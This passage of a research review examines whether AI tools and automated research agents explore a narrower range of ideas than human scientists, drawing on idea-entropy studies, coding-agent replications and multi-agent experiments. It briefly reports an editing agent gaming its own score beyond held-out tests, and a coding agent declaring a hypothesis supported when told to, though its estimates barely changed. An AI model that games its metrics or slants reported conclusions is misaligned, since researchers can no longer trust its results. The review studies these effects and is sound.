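AI papers can therefore be narrower than other papers while science as a whole stays about as varied as before. These results would conflict only if AI papers became a large part of the literature and the average distance still didn't change.

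### AI research, where the tool is also the subject

Hao and colleagues' comparison is hard to apply to AI research because there is no natural group of AI researchers who don't use AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues did include computer science, where 23.5% of works that reported a method in 2024 used AI. Works using AI were again more concentrated than other works, but the gap was smaller than in most fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues also say that using AI is difficult to separate from developing it when the new method is the research question.

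The proposed feedback loop could be stronger in AI, because a better language model gives AI researchers both a better tool and a more interesting thing to study. In geology, by contrast, a better neural network for classifying rocks doesn't make rocks a more popular subject. Work on language models and computer code also has plenty of data and tests that a computer can score, so AI tools may speed it up more than work on questions that nobody knows how to measure. This is an inference from the natural sciences, and Hao and colleagues didn't test it.

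Bekkerman and colleagues' results suggest that language models haven't yet sped up the narrowing of computer science. The average distance fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and by about 0.0011 a year afterwards. If writing papers with language models quickly narrowed the range of subjects, computer science should have been one of the first fields to show it, because computer scientists adopted the models early. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, but no more than 9% in mathematics papers.

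But the slowdown doesn't show that language models made the field more varied. The change is small and wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The figures also cover all of computer science, not only AI.

Some of the fall in computer science may come from the format of the papers. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI, and the most common terms support this. "Large language models" wasn't among the top 1,000 terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025. But the name of the NeurIPS conference also rose, from 107th to 15th, probably because it appears in reference lists and page footers. The researchers removed stock phrases only from the health and life sciences. Conference names make the size of the decline less certain, though they partly reflect a paper's topic, since a paper that cites NeurIPS is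 probably related to machine learning.

Close matches have become more common in AI too. In the machine learning papers Doron-Arad and Mossel studied, the share of matching text in 2025 was 2.8 times its earlier level, even after they removed generic passages about machine learning. They found a similar rise in preprints listed under AI, machine learning and language. But they compared each preprint with all the available earlier papers, so there were more possible matches for later preprints.

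More capable tools might have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. When its abilities are limited or moderate, it makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work. Above some level of ability, it makes more novel research worthwhile. Yong Li, one of Hao's co-authors, likewise told *Science* that future autonomous systems could broaden research again. If Gans and Li are right, most of the evidence so far comes from tools too weak to show how automated researchers would choose their subjects.

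## Whether automated researchers explore a narrower range than people

Researchers can directly test whether AI systems come up with a narrower range of research ideas than people by giving both the same starting point. In the comparison closest to the human baseline, language models produced a much narrower mix of ideas than people did. Other comparisons found a smaller gap or none. The best-known evidence that automated researchers converge comes from an experiment that didn't measure how varied a human team's work would have been.

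### Ideas from the same earlier papers

Chen and colleagues compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas that nine language models generated from the same earlier work. The models' motivations were less varied than people's, with a normalised entropy between 0.550 and 0.758, compared with 0.926 for people. The gap was smaller for methods, where the models scored between 0.723 and 0.879 and people scored 0.920.

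Most of the gap comes from ideas that started from a need to connect separate lines of work. These made up 12.1% of human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas.

The gap is wider in the 5,994 machine learning papers, which are the best match for AI research:

| Machine learning papers only | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.952 | 0.383–0.699 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.968 | 0.641–0.896 |
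| Motivation is to connect separate work | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Method is to combine existing approaches | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |

The entropy of people's motivations is equivalent to about 6.4 equally common kinds of motivation out of seven, while the models' scores are equivalent to between 2.1 and 3.9. People's motivations were more varied in machine learning than in the natural sciences, where their entropy was 0.822, but eight of the nine models were less varied in machine learning.

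Chen and colleagues then summarized each human idea, and each idea from two of the models, in one sentence and looked at the main verb. It was "integrate" in 34.2% of the summaries of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, and "replace" in 0.92% of the models' and 9.13% of the human ones. People more often proposed changing one specific part of an existing method.

The two models' ideas also resembled each other, though the models came from different companies. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two models' ideas for the same paper had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 between one model's idea and the human idea and 0.78 for the other model. A field that used several models might therefore gain less variety than you would expect from the number of models.

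### What peer review could explain

The human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, and the models' ideas hadn't. Perhaps people also think of many ideas that connect separate work, but drop them when they fail or can't get them past reviewers. Suppose such ideas make up a share $x$ of people's early ideas, and each is $r$ times as likely as any other idea to reach publication. Their share of published papers is then

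$$\frac{r x}{r x + (1 - x)}$$

In machine learning this share is 14%. For people's early ideas to match those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the lowest share at 58.7%, $r$ would have to be about 0.11, meaning that ideas of this kind would be nine times less likely to reach publication than other ideas. To match the model with the highest share, they would have to be almost 29 times less likely. Publication probably filters out some of these ideas, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

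The task may explain more. Each model had to propose one idea based only on a handful of papers, and the instructions included "synthesize the research gap", so connecting the papers was a natural response. A human author could also draw on experimental results, failed projects and conversations with colleagues.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the wording on two models. More neutral instructions lowered the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording is not the main reason the models propose such ideas so often. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts raised the share for both. Every version still asked for one idea from a small set of papers, so these tests can't show what the models would propose if they could start from their own experiments.

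### What the AI labeller could explain

GPT-5.4-mini assigned all the labels. Two of the researchers checked 150 of them, and their agreement with the model was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are probably higher than they would have been if the researchers had chosen labels themselves, because they saw the model's label and judged whether it was acceptable, and people agree more easily with a label they have been shown.

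Random labelling mistakes would make both sets of labels more even, so they would not create the gap, but a bias could. For example, the labeller might have reacted to the word "integrate" even when connecting fields was a minor part of the idea.

Unlike the AI ideas, the human ideas were also extracted from finished papers, by an AI system that was told to record how each paper departed from earlier work. This may have made human ideas look more like departures and less like connections. Having people label a few hundred ideas without knowing who wrote them would settle much of this uncertainty.

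### Distances between AI ideas

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* measures variety without labels. It covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, generated by five language models, each run in five set-ups. Every idea started from five papers. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* reports that 90.4% of the AI ideas introduced a new method, but only 10.5% had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers.

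The comparison's design may explain part of the 7.5% gap. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, and the human papers in this comparison were the starting papers themselves. If the five papers were random points in a research area, their average position would vary less than half as much as a single paper's position. The effect is weaker here because the five papers were related, but human ideas built from the same five papers might also have been closer together than the papers were.

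The computer science areas included radio networks and error-correcting codes, so this study says little about AI research in particular.

### Whether reasoning widens the range

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may produce ideas as varied as people's. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* took research puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and gave them to 26 language models. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had. Of the 6,749 authors who rated AI hypotheses about their own papers, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

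The researchers measured diversity from the text of the hypotheses rather than from the ratings. The 19 models without reasoning converged on similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models proposed more varied ones, and the researchers found no significant difference in diversity between these and the human authors' hypotheses.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite. When they turned on reasoning in two models, the motivations behind the models' ideas became less varied. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481, and the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.620.

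Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. For example, one hypothesis about why a drug helps only some patients might involve their genes, and another their diet. The study of preprints would count these as varied because their content is very different. Under Chen and colleagues' labels, both would fall into the same category because both try to explain something unexplained. Reasoning could therefore make the content of ideas more varied while making their form more uniform.

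Switching reasoning on and off in the same model also isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing groups of different models, but Chen and colleagues did this with only two models.

Predictions that something would have no effect nearly disappeared with all 26 models. The human authors made them in 0.8% of papers, and every model made them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Losing such rare predictions barely changes an average distance, but they can save other scientists years of wasted work.

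The study left out arXiv, partly because the models might have memorised its papers and partly because computing research rarely takes the form of hypotheses. It therefore contains almost no AI research.

### Coding agents with a fixed question

In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did it 20 times with no memory of earlier runs, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

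The human teams ran an average of 15.9 statistical models each, compared with 17.9 for Codex and 52.9 for Claude Code. None of the agents' models was identical to a human team's. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it.

More analyses aren't necessarily more varied, and the agents strongly favored some choices. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. Claude Code tried one measure of changing immigration in 60% of its runs and Codex tried it in 40%, compared with 10% of human teams.

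The agents could also search the web, where they might have read about the original 73 teams' methods. The lack of exact matches suggests the agents didn't simply copy those methods.

This is good evidence that AI agents don't always settle on a single method. But the researchers chose the question and the data, so it doesn't show whether agents would choose varied questions. The agents also had no score to improve and couldn't see one another's results. A score and shared results could each push a group of researchers towards the same approach.

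Varied methods didn't stop instructions from swaying the conclusions either. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely changed.

### Entropy collapse among nine Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which the agents did have a score and could share results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude agents study how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's imperfect judgements. The task stands in for a problem people may face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

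One team chose its own directions, while each agent in the other team started with a different, loosely worded direction from the researchers. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families the nine agents were working on.

The agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. The agents with assigned directions stayed spread out, made faster progress and reached a higher final score.

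If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If seven of them move to self-training while the other two stay put, it falls to about 1 bit, the same as for an even split between two families. Some crowding happens by chance, so nine researchers who each picked one of the eleven families at random would average about 2.5 bits.

The team with assigned directions started with high entropy by design. It is more interesting that its agents stayed spread out and that the team did better. But there was only one team of each kind. The margins of error come from resampling agents within a team, and those agents read one another's results, so the margins don't measure how much a second team might have differed.

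In the experiment's main result, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong model, while people closed 23%. Two of the researchers produced the human result by spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The agents worked for five days, or about 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000. They could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

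These scores don't show whose ideas were more varied. The two researchers were improving existing methods, not looking for new ones, and Wen and colleagues don't report entropy for a human team. Nine people with the same scoreboard and a shared forum might also have concentrated on self-training.

The gains didn't carry over when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tested a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, rather than the one that had scored 0.97.

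### How a single agent narrows over time

An agent working alone can also narrow its search. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied agents that repeatedly edit the program used to train an AI model, run it, and keep the edit if the score improves. The researchers ran this loop for 500 rounds on four language tasks.

The number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%. On one task, the entropy over nine kinds of edit fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common kinds at round 30 to 3.3 at round 300. Someone who compared only the text of the code would have missed this decline, because the agents kept changing different lines in different ways.

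Narrowing is harmless if the agent has found the edits that work best, but this agent was partly learning how to raise one score. By round 300, it had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on its own score as on separate tests.

He and colleagues did not include a human comparison. A person who made 500 changes to one small program would presumably also run out of new kinds of change to try, and might start to fit the program to the test.

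### When agents follow the literature

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic follow-up from August 2026, teams of five Claude agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across the ten problems, the normalised entropy of the agents' methods stayed near 0.5 and drifted slightly down. With seven to ten families of method, that is about as varied as using three families equally often.

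Each problem had its own dominant method. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The researchers think the agents followed the dominant literature on each problem. If so, much of the narrowness comes from human research, and a human team that read the same papers might have been just as narrow.

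The study paid 28 experienced researchers, who wrote 30 ideas for seven of the problems. This is about four ideas per problem, too few for a useful comparison of entropy. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method had the same core mechanism, training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure.

The follow-up also casts doubt on the benefit of assigned directions. Thirty runs that started from a human idea had final scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea didn't help either. Across the ten problems, teams that explored more broadly didn't score higher.

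This conflicts with the April result, possibly because the researchers assigned loose directions in April but in August assigned one specific idea that the agent had to try first. The August agents also began with a shared literature review and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have needed less help. Or the April result may have been luck, since it compared just two teams.

### Methods for restoring diversity

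Researchers have tried several ways to widen the range of AI ideas, with mixed results. The first two rows of the table show the effective number of kinds of edit after 300 rounds. The other rows show the average distance between ideas, which was 0.599 for human papers.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More randomness in the model's output | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| He and colleagues' sampling method | 3.3 | 5.5 |
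| Agents with different roles | 0.546 | 0.541 |
| Literature search, with other additions | 0.546 | 0.548–0.570 |
| Ideas from different language models | 0.550 | 0.570 |

Adding more randomness did very little to widen the range. It probably changes the wording of a proposal more than the idea behind it.

In the closest test of personas, agents with different roles discussed and worked on one proposal together. Their ideas were no more varied than those from a single prompt. The test doesn't show what would happen if each persona made its own proposal.

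Ideas were further from the papers they started with when the model used retrieval, which let it search for more papers. The distance was 0.265 without retrieval and between 0.313 and 0.382 with it, compared with 0.410 for later human papers. But the ideas were hardly more spread out from one another. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so retrieval may not have caused the increase in distance.

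Mixing language models closed about two-fifths of the gap with human papers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that different models produce similar but not identical ideas.

Telling agents to be original doesn't seem to be enough to make them explore as widely as people. All five set-ups in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* used prompts asking for novel ideas, one of them for ideas "unlike anything seen before", and all produced ideas that covered a narrower range than human papers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes prompts more specific than the usual request for novelty, which ask each agent whether it is just following a trend and which assumptions everyone else shares.

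He and colleagues' method worked best on their own measures. At each round, the agent proposes several edits, and the program chooses among them with weights that favour neglected kinds:

$$w = \frac{1}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of recent edits that were of the same kind. If half of the recent edits changed the learning rate, another such edit gets a weight of 2, while an edit of a kind that made up 5% gets a weight of 20. The program also rejects edits that closely resemble any of the last 200 it accepted. Every ten rounds, it checks the results on a separate test and undoes recent changes if the agent's own score has risen much faster than the score on that test.

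With these additions, the number of kinds of edit fell by 21% instead of 68%. Part of this smaller decline is to be expected, because the method rewards almost the same thing that the researchers measured. The agent's results on tests that no part of the system had used are better evidence. The share of its improvement that carried over to those tests rose from 41% to 74%, while the agent's own score barely fell. But the weights can only spread work more evenly over the nine kinds of edit on the list, and can't add new kinds.

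### Novelty judges

In the August study, two extra agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, where the human ideas scored 36, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, where they scored 41.

These scores may be unreliable, because AI judges seem to favour AI ideas. In the study of preprints, two AI judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale). The AI judges' ratings also agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, with no correlation above 0.35.

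Ideas can also be novel without being diverse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. A judge that scores ideas one at a time would approve all of them.

### Who chooses the directions

If assigned directions keep agents from converging, the range of their work depends on who writes those directions. In the April experiment, the researchers wrote them. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool again leaned heavily towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it. The agents also did much worse with this pool than with loose directions, partly because many ideas that sounded good did not work.

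People can add directions that the AI system neglects, but they have their own preferences. In the study of preprints, scientists were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own work. They also gave about two and a half times as much weight to a hypothesis's plausibility as to its novelty. A scientist who picks from a varied list of AI ideas may therefore end up with a narrow selection.

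The researchers who write the list may also not know what will work. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. This is a reason to assign some directions that seem unpromising, which costs much less when an agent's time is about $22 an hour.

The list can also hide concentration at a higher level. The task in the April experiment was to train a language model, so nine agents spread evenly over nine families of method would have had the maximum entropy and still have done nothing outside deep learning. The loops that He and colleagues studied and the August follow-up were also limited to deep learning, so none of these experiments can show whether an automated researcher would ever abandon the field's dominant approach.

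As with the four imaginary laboratories, variety within each team doesn't guarantee variety across the field. If ten laboratories take their nine directions from the same literature review, the field has nine directions in total, not ninety.

### Models that newer ones have replaced

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these studies. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The April experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, and He and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.7. The coding agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

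It is hard to predict whether newer models will be more varied. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), and in every family the larger model's motivations were less varied (lower entropy). In machine learning alone, this held for two of the three families. GPT-5.4 also had the narrowest range of the five models in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the most capable models that Chen and colleagues tested, had the most varied motivations. Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make models more varied, and how a company trains its models may matter more than their size.
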